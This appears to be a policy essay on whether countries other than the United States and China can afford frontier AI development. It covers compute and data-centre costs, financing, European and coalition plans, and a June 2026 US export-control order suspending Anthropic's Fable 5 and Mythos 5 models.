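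Following is cheaper than leading because the leader has already found out what works. A follower can learn from papers and rumours, or distil the leader's models. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If followers need fewer experiments, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but its share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. The test is also weak, because a follower can save on both experiments and final runs. OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai, which is better evidence that following is cheaper, though the two companies differ in many other ways.

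The leading developers' compute spending has risen sharply since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of running models for customers. If half goes to research, which is a guess, each company now spends $20 to $25 billion a year on research compute.

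### The data centre

A typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost as high as $50 billion, The Information reports.

For comparison, Hinkley Point C, the nuclear power station under construction in the west of England, will cost more than £30 billion in 2015 prices. States sometimes back projects of this size, but a nuclear plant should run for 60 years, while most of the money in an AI data centre goes on servers that will be out of date in about five. In Epoch AI's model, one gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $8.5 billion a year when spread over the life of the equipment. The figure falls to $7 billion if the equipment lasts seven years and rises to $13 billion if the owner replaces it after three,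 as a developer trying to stay at the frontier might have to.

One gigawatt is also no longer enough for a leading developer. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and some forecasters expect both OpenAI and Anthropic to have five or six by the end of 2026. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, five or six gigawatts would cost $43 to $51 billion a year, which is close to Brockman's $50 billion. Buying that capacity outright would cost about $200 billion.

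Electricity is another limit, and money alone can't remove it quickly. Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would use about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. One gigawatt is therefore about 3 percent of British capacity. Britain could power a few one-gigawatt sites but could not keep up with the American build-out for long without new power stations.

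### Keeping a programme going

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show what it costs one company to stay at the frontier. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year.

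A state would not need to match this, because much of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers around the world. A government that wanted only a research laboratory, with one gigawatt of compute and a thousand technical staff, would spend about $8.5 billion a year on compute. The staff would cost $330 million a year at $330,000 each, the median pay Cottier and colleagues assumed for the models they studied. Top researchers now earn far more, but even at ten times that rate the staff would cost less than half as much as the compute. The whole programme would cost perhaps $9 to $12 billion a year.

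Such a laboratory would start with about half the capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and would then fall further behind unless its budget grew as fast as its competitors'. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, and Anthropic's fourfold. To keep pace, a programme that began at $10 billion would need $30 to $40 billion a year later and $90 to $160 billion the year after that, which is growth that no finance ministry plans for outside a war.

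### Comparison with real budgets

If a run costs *C* now and its cost grows *g*-fold a year, it will pass a budget *B* after

*t* = ln(*B*/*C*) / ln(*g*) years.

If a training run cost $1 billion and costs grew 2.4-fold a year, a run would cost $50 billion in about 4.5 years, or in about 3.1 years if costs grew 3.5-fold a year. The table applies the same calculation to three real budgets, in approximate dollar values, and compares them with the yearly cost of one gigawatt.

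| Yearly budget | Size | Share taken by a $1bn run | Share taken by one gigawatt | Years until one run costs as much, at 2.4-fold growth | At 3.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean government spending on AI, 2026 | $7bn | 14% | 121% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Research by French public bodies | $24bn | 4% | 35% | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| An illustrative $50bn | $50bn | 2% | 17% | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| British defence | $80bn | 1% | 11% | 5.0 | 3.5 |

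Britain, France and South Korea could each pay for a large training run today. Britain could do it with a little over 1 percent of its defence budget. One gigawatt of compute would cost much more, equal to a third of what French public bodies spend on all research and more than South Korea's whole AI budget.

The formula also implies that doubling the budget postpones the crossing by only nine or ten months if costs grow 2.4-fold a year, and by less than seven months if they grow 3.5-fold. For the same reason, uncertainty about today's cost hardly affects the conclusion. If the newest runs cost $3 billion, all the dates in the table move about a year earlier.

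The growth rate matters much more, and costs cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year indefinitely. Five years at that rate would raise the cost of a run from $1 billion to over $500 billion, which would strain even the hyperscalers. Epoch AI expects that OpenAI and Anthropic could soon take up most of the world's spare AI compute. After that, fourfold annual growth would require total investment in chips and data centres to more than double each year. That investment already approaches $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, so it could keep growing that fast only if AI sped up the whole economy. The crossing dates for the larger budgets are therefore probably too early.

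Frontier AI development costs much less than a large country's national budget. The British government spends about £1.3 trillion a year, and the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 is roughly 3 percent of that. Britain spent £70 billion on its furlough scheme during the pandemic. A government that believed its survival depended on frontier AI could pay for a serious attempt for a year or two, but it would have to borrow the money or take it from pensions, hospitals or defence, and then find a much larger sum the following year.

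Governments have committed far less so far. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings points out that the public contribution has shrunk since the EU announced the plan in February 2025. At the minimum target, the whole programme would cost about $35 billion, slightly less than a single one-gigawatt data centre in Epoch AI's model.

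### Where the companies get the money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their plans for the full year total $720 to $740 billion, excluding Oracle. Estimates for the hyperscalers as a group range from over $690 billion, from the data company FactSet (2026), to $777 billion, from the fund manager Vanguard. Analysts' consensus forecast for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

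Private investment figures greatly exaggerate the gap between American and Chinese investment in AI. Brookings cites Stanford's estimate that American private AI investment reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the money that the state directs, and neither figure includes what large companies such as Google or Alibaba invest from their own revenue. The AI Futures Project's ratio of about four to one for spending on AI chips is probably a better guide.

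China's true total is much higher than $12.4 billion and would be hard to match. If $12.4 billion were the full amount, a large European state could match it, which would be a problem for premise 4. But the research budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai show that a single company can get close to the frontier with a small part of the true total, at least if it has leaders to learn from.

Some of the capital also comes from outside the United States and China. Japan's SoftBank is among OpenAI's largest investors, Abu Dhabi's MGX has also invested in OpenAI, and Singapore's sovereign fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. Other countries thus have capital for frontier AI and choose to invest it in American companies, where they expect the best return. Their shares give them part of the profits but no say over whom the US government allows to use the models.

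The American companies can spend on this scale for three reasons.

**Customers pay for much of frontier development.** Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, well above its compute bill, although its growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht 2026) reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter and attributes it largely to computing costs. That explanation can't be right if compute cost less than $10 billion. Much of the loss was probably an accounting charge. Anthropic's earlier results included a paper loss of about $80 billion, which arose because its rising share price made its convertible notes more valuable (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still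 had $131 billion, so investors had so far paid for very little of its computing.

If a model disappoints, Google can rent out the chips or use them to choose advertisements. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers. A state laboratory with no cloud business would find it harder to reuse its chips.

**Frontier developers can borrow against future revenue.** Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the deal borrows the money from investment funds and banks, buys the chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease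 payments repay the lenders.

Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google guarantees part of the rent. Anthropic needed lenders to believe in its future sales, and suppliers rich enough to reassure them, rather than $50 billion in cash.

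### Why a treasury cannot easily do the same

Most rich governments borrow at less than 8.5 percent, so the interest rate is not the obstacle. A government could also copy Broadcom and guarantee a national developer's leases instead of buying the chips, which would cost nothing unless the developer failed. But lenders would still want a developer with plausible revenue, which most countries lack. A new national model would have to compete for customers with better American models and with Chinese ones that anyone can download. Brookings similarly argues that the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model is weak.

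Without customers, taxpayers would have to cover the entire cost for as long as the programme ran. But parliaments usually approve funding one year at a time, and a new government can cancel its predecessor's programme. The state would also be putting all its money into one or two developers. American investors have backed many, so the United States will still have a frontier developer if several fail.

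Pay would be another, smaller difficulty. Few governments could offer a researcher ten times a minister's salary without a scandal, even if the total cost were modest, so most would probably have to put the work in a company outside the civil service.

The EU faces additional legal limits on what it can borrow. Changes to its long-term budget need the agreement of every member state, and repayment of its pandemic debt begins in 2028. Brookings describes the obstacles as "political and legal rather than financial". That is fair for a programme of tens of billions a year, but would be less fair if spending had to triple every year.

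Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar conclusion for small and middle powers. They think these states can realistically control how they run and govern AI models, but not train new ones at the leaders' pace.

### Would cheaper training change this?

Better chips and methods reduce the cost of reaching any given level of ability. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $300 million in three years, even without better methods. So far, though, the leading developers have put such savings into larger runs, and the cost of frontier training has kept rising.

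Cheaper training therefore makes it easier to build last year's frontier model but not this year's. The Chinese companies' budgets show that this weakens premise 4 considerably for a country content to stay a year behind. Staying a year behind may get more expensive if American companies succeed in preventing distillation, since followers would have to do more of the experiments themselves.

### Would a fall in AI investment?

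A fall is quite possible. In June Epoch AI found that capital spending at the five hyperscalers was growing by about 70 percent a year while their operating cash flow was growing by only 23 percent, and projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. The projection was about right. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in that quarter, though one-off payments contributed at Google. The companies are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its life, but they increasingly depend on lenders. According to the bond manager PIMCO, they have also signed $822 billion of future leases that are not yet on their balance sheets.

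Anthropic's position is riskier. It warned investors that much of its revenue is "not subject to long-term contractual commitments", while its commitments to pay for computing last for years. If customers cut back, it would still have to make those payments.

Even without a crash, hyperscaler investment would level off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, according to forecasts reported by Vanguard. That is still about 14 times the British defence budget, so no middle power would match that spending. But the cost of reaching the frontier would rise more slowly. If the cost of a training run grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would take nearly ten years to go from $1 billion to $50 billion, and a government could plan for that.

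A crash would help a state that was ready to buy, because chips would be cheap and researchers would be looking for work. But the hardware would lose more than a quarter of its value each year, and the hyperscalers could outbid most governments for it if their older businesses stayed profitable. Investors would probably also abandon weaker developers such as Mistral before they abandoned OpenAI. A crash large enough to matter would also reduce tax revenue just when the government needed it. China might gain the most, because its state-directed funding depends less on investor sentiment.

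## Could several states together build a third frontier effort?

Premises 1 to 4 compare the United States and China with other states one at a time. A fairer test might compare them with several states together, because the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many countries use it. Ten governments sharing one laboratory could each pay a tenth of the training bill and still have the whole model, although each would also need chips to run it.

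### What would the members bring?

The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea together produced about $33 trillion in 2025, slightly more than the United States and about 70 percent more than China. They also have plenty of savings. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness put household savings in the EU at €1.39 trillion in 2022, compared with €840 billion in the United States. These economies are home to ASML, the Korean memory makers, Japan's suppliers of chipmaking materials, and much of the world's car, aircraft, drug and robot industries.

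The states that might join a third effort have very little computing power. The fullest case for a shared frontier model is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo whose signatories include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. It lists 79,000 H100-equivalents for the G7 countries other than the United States, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. These totals cover only known clusters, so all three are far too low, but the ratios are still informative. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one American site, the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

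The memo's assessment of the available talent is more optimistic. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A well-funded project could probably recruit some of them. But the count includes people from countries that might never join, and a heavily cited researcher may not have trained a frontier model recently, or ever.

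### The price of a shared laboratory

In June 2026, just after Washington's order led Anthropic to suspend two models, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated what it would cost a group of democracies to build a frontier laboratory of their own. The answer was about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300bn |
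| Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to limit opposition at home | $80bn |
| Staff, including about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical workers | $65bn |
| Buying about half of the members' existing AI companies | $25bn |
| Renting compute until the new sites open | $25bn |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13bn |
| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3bn |

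Leicht warns that the hardware figures could be far off. They come to about $50 billion per gigawatt, which matches Jensen Huang's estimate and is well above Epoch AI's $38 billion. Leicht assumes that an inexperienced buyer in a tight market would pay more.

Spending $500 billion over four years would take a little under 0.4 percent of the five economies' combined output each year. Germany alone set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, to be spent over 12 years. A coalition could afford the laboratory, but the laboratory might not be large enough. After four years it would have about as much capacity as some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have at the end of 2026. Leicht argues that the project could manage with less capacity than its competitors because it would have few customers at first. That would help, but the American companies will keep expanding during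 those four years.

Cost estimates for frontier AI go out of date quickly. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would already cost about $36 billion. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion, which would put the price close to $600 billion now.

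### What governments are building now

The EU's programme is the largest of the three below, and the only one that several states share. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for advanced AI. The target in the July 2026 tender is €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public. The original €20 billion was a total the Commission hoped to mobilise, so the fairer comparison is with the full €30 billion. Brookings sees the new plan as a smaller public commitment, which is true only if all of the original €20 billion was to be public. The planned hardware has grown slightly, from five sites with at least 100,000 chips each to as many as seven with at least 600,000 between them. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026)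 lists three large sites and four medium ones.

The schedule and the funding are more worrying. Abecassis and colleagues expected the chips by 2027, but Brookings now expects no site to open before about the middle of 2028. According to Open Future, only about €1 billion of EU money is certain. Member states are supposed to match it, and further EU money depends on the next long-term EU budget, which governments have yet to agree. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the original 12 November deadline for bids to 4 February 2027 for one of the two lots, because some states had not finished their budget procedures.

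The public money will pay for guaranteed purchases of computing time. This is sensible, since operators can borrow more easily against a government contract. But the operators will sell that time to start-ups, universities, companies and public bodies, and the tender doesn't require anyone to train a frontier model. If the chips are about as fast as Nvidia's B300, the seven sites together will have roughly as much computing power as Colossus 2 has today.

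Japan has chosen a narrower goal. Noetra, a venture selected by the government's technology development agency, is building models for robots and other machines that work in the physical world. It has 44 investors, including MUFG Bank, and its research partners include Sony, Honda and SoftBank. Its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips is large enough for serious research. The cluster would have less than 1 percent as many chips as Leicht's plan, though each Rubin is faster than the Blackwells in that plan. Noetra has no model to judge yet. It plans one that handles many kinds of data around the 2028 fiscal year and one designed for robotics around 2030.

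South Korea has the best results so far. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project gives public support to competing teams and drops the weaker ones. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025, eliminated two in January, and then added the start-up Motif, which later built the highest-scoring Korean model. That model is still well behind the frontier, but South Korea reached this level within about a year and on a modest budget. Its success weakens the case for pooling, because one government that could choose and drop teams quickly has achieved more than a group of 18 governments that have to agree.

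### Is €500 billion enough?

After EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe needed €500 billion for computing power and top models of its own. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that the money would come from private investors and the next EU budget, and that she promised a financing proposal. EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) notes that the EU has not adopted this figure as a funding goal.

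On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a plan to raise Europe's share of the world's compute to 15 percent by 2030. He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same target in September but said Europe had one year, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*. The Commission has promised only to review Snabe's recommendations, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

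Von der Leyen and Snabe seem to want slightly different things. She warned that if Europe relied on foreign AI, its progress would be "at the mercy of others". He said that "the winner will not be the region with the most powerful AI", but the society that uses it best, and his six priority sectors are industries such as health, transport and farming. Both statements appear in NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026).

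The €500 billion also looks too small for the 15 percent target. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, projects about 370 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide in 2031. Europe would have 21 gigawatts, up from 2 at the end of 2026, but that would still be only a little above 5 percent of the total. A 15 percent share would be about 55 gigawatts, and €500 billion would buy about 15 gigawatts at Epoch AI's price. Even if the world built only half as much as forecast, Europe would need nearly twice that sum to reach 15 percent.

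American companies could cover part of the difference. In its more ambitious scenario, Europe 2031 assumes that Europe would attract more of their investment. The American companies' data centres would count towards the 15 percent, but European governments would not control the chips inside them.

### What stands in the way?

Governments compete for the data centres, the jobs and the leading role for their own companies, which slows a shared project. In Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's financial model, opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, over 5 percent of its lifetime value. Finland and Canada do well in their ranking of countries, while Germany comes last because its projects take longest. A project that chose its sites for speed might therefore build little in Germany, which would probably be one of its main funders. Leicht also wants the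 project to absorb companies such as Mistral and Cohere without keeping their present structures, which France and Canada might well refuse. According to Brookings, Japan and South Korea still do not fully trust each other with technology.

Europe has overcome this kind of rivalry before, but not reliably. Airbus had a balance sheet, binding orders from its first customers and responsibility for delivering an aircraft. Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a shared cloud and data system, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one organisation had to deliver. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings proposes that an AI coalition follow the Airbus model. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions, and large decisions would require a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

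EU borrowing requires unanimity, new sources of EU revenue need ratification in each country, and opponents would probably challenge the legal basis in court. But these limits apply only to money the EU raises as a body. A few governments could fund a joint company directly, as the founders of Airbus did, and could also promise to buy its products. European public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and Brookings argues that a binding commitment to spend a share of this on a project's products would give the project revenue to borrow against. However, trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, and hospitals or railways might end up with worse AI than they could buy from an American company. Still, the need for unanimity explains the lack of an EU bond better than it explains the lack of any joint project.

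The coalition would also need American chips, because no member makes a substitute for Nvidia's best. Noetra depends on them, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for the gigafactories, according to european.cloud (2026). Brookings suggests stockpiles, support for Samsung and the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, and smaller models that need less compute, but accepts that these would not close the gap. Leicht adds that AI coding agents now do much of the work in leading laboratories, so the project would have to rent them from the companies it was trying to catch until it had built its own.

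In the interview with Reed, Leicht doubts that Washington, having considered Fable 5 too dangerous to leave on the open market, would keep selling chips to a foreign project that wanted to build an equivalent. Washington could also use tariffs or intelligence cooperation to put pressure on the project's members. Brookings thinks the objection to "duplicative initiatives" in the State Department's draft letter on Pax Silica could cover a project run entirely by allies, because the letter never names China.

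Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If the United States cut off chip sales, the coalition would withhold the lithography machines, materials and memory that American companies need. It would ask only that the sales continue, and Nvidia, which wants more customers, would have strong reason to lobby for this. But Leicht also thinks that Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are unlikely to join reliably, because they depend on American security guarantees, and expects the core members to be the EU, Canada and Australia. That coalition would be easier to assemble, but its shield would be much weaker. Without South Korea and Japan, it would lose the memory chips and most of the materials, and its main leverage would be the lithography machines made by ASML, which itself depends on American parts.

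The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that the same countries first try the cheaper step of pooling their supply-chain leverage to negotiate access to American models. If Washington could split the group in those talks by dealing with members one at a time, it could do the same to a $500 billion laboratory, and the members would learn this before building one. Negotiating first seems sensible, although failed talks would use up time. Even on Leicht's optimistic schedule, the project would need about two years from its launch to deploy a frontier model. EU leaders are not due to return to the subject until February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026).

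Chips are the only one of these obstacles that the members clearly lack the means to overcome. They have the money and could probably find the people and electricity, but they couldn't replace Nvidia within the four years of Leicht's plan. Most of the other obstacles come from a lack of agreement. Leicht doubts that any treasury in the world would happily pay its share today. Willingness to pay could change faster than the supply of chips, since in 2020, within months of the start of the pandemic, the EU agreed to borrow up to €750 billion. Another sudden loss of access to American models might prompt a similar agreement.

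### A whole model, some of the parts, or neither?

Abecassis and colleagues think only a shared frontier model would let these countries avoid both dependence and weakness. They argue that foreign companies can withdraw closed models, governments may stop the release of the best open ones, and national champions are too small. They add that even if the project missed the frontier, its members would still have skilled people, good data and useful infrastructure.

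Leicht thinks a half-funded attempt would be a waste, because developers behind the frontier couldn't copy the best models if Washington withheld them, and importing those models would be cheaper if it didn't. This argument is too simple, because restrictions can be partial or short, as they were in June, and a weaker model that nobody can withdraw has some value as insurance. Leicht accepts that weaker models are useful for sensitive data and slightly reduce American leverage, but doesn't think they justify a huge joint project.

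For now, Leicht would rather allies build data centres for American companies and ask in return for access to any model sold in the United States. Winter-Levy likewise wants a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. The Chatham House paper calls alignment with one superpower the most coherent choice for many middle powers, because it is quick and spares them the cost of building everything themselves. Still, it says that although the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader", joint action should give it some autonomy and bargaining power.

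Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries build enough capacity at selected layers of AI to keep a choice of suppliers, while accepting dependence elsewhere. They would share expensive parts such as large training runs and data centres, but each would control its own applications. Brookings would start with AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where buyers care who controls the technology. It advises against competing on price with China, which installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

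This is not obviously cheaper than Leicht's laboratory. Brookings expects it to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that the most plausible European and national sources can provide only tens of billions. But governments can build it in stages, and a better power grid or a good model for factory robots is useful even if the next stage is never built. Success would not create a third frontier developer, but it would make the members harder for either superpower to dictate terms to, which challenges premise 5 more than premise 1.

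## Can Washington or Beijing cut other states off?

Most states will keep importing frontier AI, whatever they build themselves. Under Premise 5, importers must accept the supplier's terms, and the clearest test is whether the supplier's government can stop the supply. Until June 2026, the evidence came mostly from other goods, such as rare earths. That month, the US government cut foreigners off from two American models. It imposed the ban very easily but found it awkward to maintain.

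### How a hub becomes a weapon

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article about banking and the internet, Farrell and Newman describe how a state can cut others off from a global network. Such networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because a new user gains most by joining the hub that everybody else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and deny others its use, the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange payments abroad. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions that Washington had pressed for, and Iran found it much harder to get paid for its oil.

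Besides authority over the hub, a state needs laws and agencies through which it can order the hub's owner to cut others off. Farrell and Newman thought the United States was well equipped to watch the internet but poorly equipped to shut others out of it, because it had created few legal powers to do so.

A closed frontier model is an extreme hub, because users abroad lose it as soon as the developer stops serving them. The developer can also see their traffic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to catch people trying to get round the safeguards. It has since promised to notify US officials of significant misuse. These precautions are reasonable and don't concern customers' ordinary business, but a foreign ministry would have grounds to ask what else American law could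 make the company hand over.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it off general sale because it was so good at finding flaws in software. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before attackers find the flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, based in "more than 15 countries", but did not name the countries. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them.

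President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI the same day. It created a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government before release.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went on sale to the public. Three days later, at 5:21pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including foreigners on its own staff, according to the Nigerian outlet News Times (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the American law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so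 it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, the order did not keep even that ability from foreigners, who could get it from a Chinese model.

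Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had done this at the government's request, but that such a process should not become normal because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including "global partners".

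Lutnick began to relax the controls on Anthropic that day. A second letter let the company give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all of them were American. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 as well.

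| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners | Nobody outside testing |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody outside testing |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations | About 20 approved companies |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting | Approved companies |

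The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, and some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. A French company therefore lost a model it had been able to use for three days, and could go back to the one it had used the week before. The harm was mild, but it would have been more serious if hospitals or power companies had spent a year building Fable 5 into their systems, which is the future Winter-Levy and Leicht worry about.

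### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Separate regulations let the department tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because the product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

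The department often sends letters of this second kind about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world. The department had also never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration decided not to enforce, had covered only model weights.

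The weakest part of the legal case is the claim that using a model counts as exporting it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that letting a foreigner use cloud software remotely is not an export, because the user never receives the software or its source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to Fable 5. American law does treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable user sees only the model's reply, not its weights or code.

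The department's best answer would probably be that foreign users could distil the model. The essay responds that the rules already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from this type of export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable 5 an export. This argument is persuasive as a reading of the present rules, but Congress could change them. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access to controlled items.

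By Farrell and Newman's standard, Washington had full authority over the company but only doubtful authority to issue this kind of order. The doubt made little practical difference. Anthropic complained that the process was neither transparent nor fair, but complied the same evening. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government dropped the controls a week later. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review. A challenger therefore has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and few companies would keep their best product switched off while waiting for a ruling.

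The request to OpenAI was even harder to contest, because there was no order for a court to strike down. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies decide on releases. An order and a request would have had the same practical effect on a Toronto bank that wanted GPT-5.6 in late June.

### How much the episode proves

The way the decision was made is the best evidence for the view that other states are rule-takers. The letter took effect at once, which left allies no time to object. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). If the State Department had no formal say, Canada and Japan presumably had none either. No treaty or contract gave them a way to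 appeal.

Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models at their summit that month, according to the Grenada Chronicle. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, asked that any solution not be "discriminatory against partners". These governments were asking for a place on Washington's list, or for the list to be drawn up fairly. That is a weak position, although a government that helped design such a scheme would no longer be just a rule-taker.

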